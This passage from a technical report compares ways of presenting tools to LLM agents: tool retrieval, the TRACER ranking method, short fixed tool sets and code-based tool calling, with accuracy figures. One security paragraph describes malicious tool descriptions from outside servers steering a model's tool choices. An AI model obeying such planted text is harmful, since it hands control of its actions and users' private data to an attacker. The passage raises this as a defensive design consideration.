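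The same trade-off applies to how many tools a model is shown. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 120 questions with a library of 370 tools. In one version, the number of tools shown was adjusted to suit each question.

| Tools shown | Right tool appeared (%) | Picked when it appeared (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 65.0 |
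| About 2, varying | 76.9 | 93.1 | 71.7 |
| 5 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 73.3 |

Repantis and colleagues conclude that models choose less accurately when shown too many tools. The gap between 93.1% and 87.1% probably exaggerates this effect, because the shorter lists tended to include the right tool on easier questions. On the 78 questions where search ranked the right tool first, the list of varying length beat the list of five by only about one question. Overall, the list of five did slightly better, because choosing the wrong tool is no worse than not being shown the right one.

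Search by description works less well in the middle of a task, when the next step may be hard to infer from the user's words. In Kher and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 27.7% of the time with five of 128 tools selected this way, compared with 57.2% with the full list. Their method, TRACER, ranks tools by how often they followed the same sequence of calls in successful past attempts and by how similar those conversations were to the current one. With five tools selected by TRACER, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 61.9% of the time and used 80% fewer input tokens.

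TRACER helped most where a narrow tool competed with a broad one. On steps that needed one of five specific order-management tools, GPT-5.4, given the full list of tools, chose a general order-lookup tool instead 36.4% of the time. TRACER reduced this to 16.4%.

The gains were smaller when GPT-5.4 continued from its own choices, including wrong ones. It did worse with TRACER than with the full list in 8 of 12 settings. TRACER's best result was on the largest library, where it matched the full list while showing 23% of the tools. In a banking test, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 55.0% of the time with the full list and 45.7% with five tools from TRACER. The full list did better because a few general tools, such as document search, were useful at almost any point. Always including three such tools raised TRACER's result to 51.6%. Anthropic similarly advises developers to keep the three to five most-used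 tools loaded and search for the rest.

A new calendar tool would be at a disadvantage under TRACER because it appears in no past attempts. Whenever a familiar sequence of calls strongly suggested other tools, TRACER would leave the calendar off the list it gives the model. A developer could keep the calendar on the list until enough people had used it.

### When a short fixed set is the better choice

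A system with only Husky's four tools and a calendar has little reason to search for tools. At the average length in Anthropic's example, the five tool descriptions would take up about 5,000 tokens. Searching adds a step and may miss the right tool, and Anthropic says it helps less when a system has fewer than ten tools or uses all of its tools often.

A small set of tools is also easier to test. Any two tools might suit the same step, so n tools have n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check. Five tools have 10 pairs, and the 58 tools in Anthropic's example have 1,653. A developer can write test questions for all 10 pairs and rerun them after each change. If the tools come from outside servers, the list may also change without the developer's knowledge.

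Security is another reason to use a fixed set of tools. Its developer can write or check every description, but a description from an outside server may contain text meant to make the model call that tool. Rai found that one malicious description could completely control the choices of a language model that preselected tools. For a system that reads private appointments, this risk may matter more than a few points of accuracy.

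A short tool list can still give access to many tools. In Rai's main experiment, models had only two actions, searching for tools and running a program that calls them. This raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 85.7% with all 42 tools listed to 99.2%, and Nemotron-3-Nano's from 36.1% to 55.5%. The two models used 84% and 90% fewer tokens, respectively. Gemma-4-26B's gain, from 86.6% to 89.1%, could be due to chance. With 2,000 tools, the same approach solved nine of the ten tasks in the small test.

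This design depends on a model that is good at calling tools from code. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) found that 11 of 14 models did at least as well with code as with ordinary tool requests, and that GPT-5.6 Sol gained 10.6 points. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini lost between 20 and 27 points. For models like these, a short list of ordinary tools is safer.
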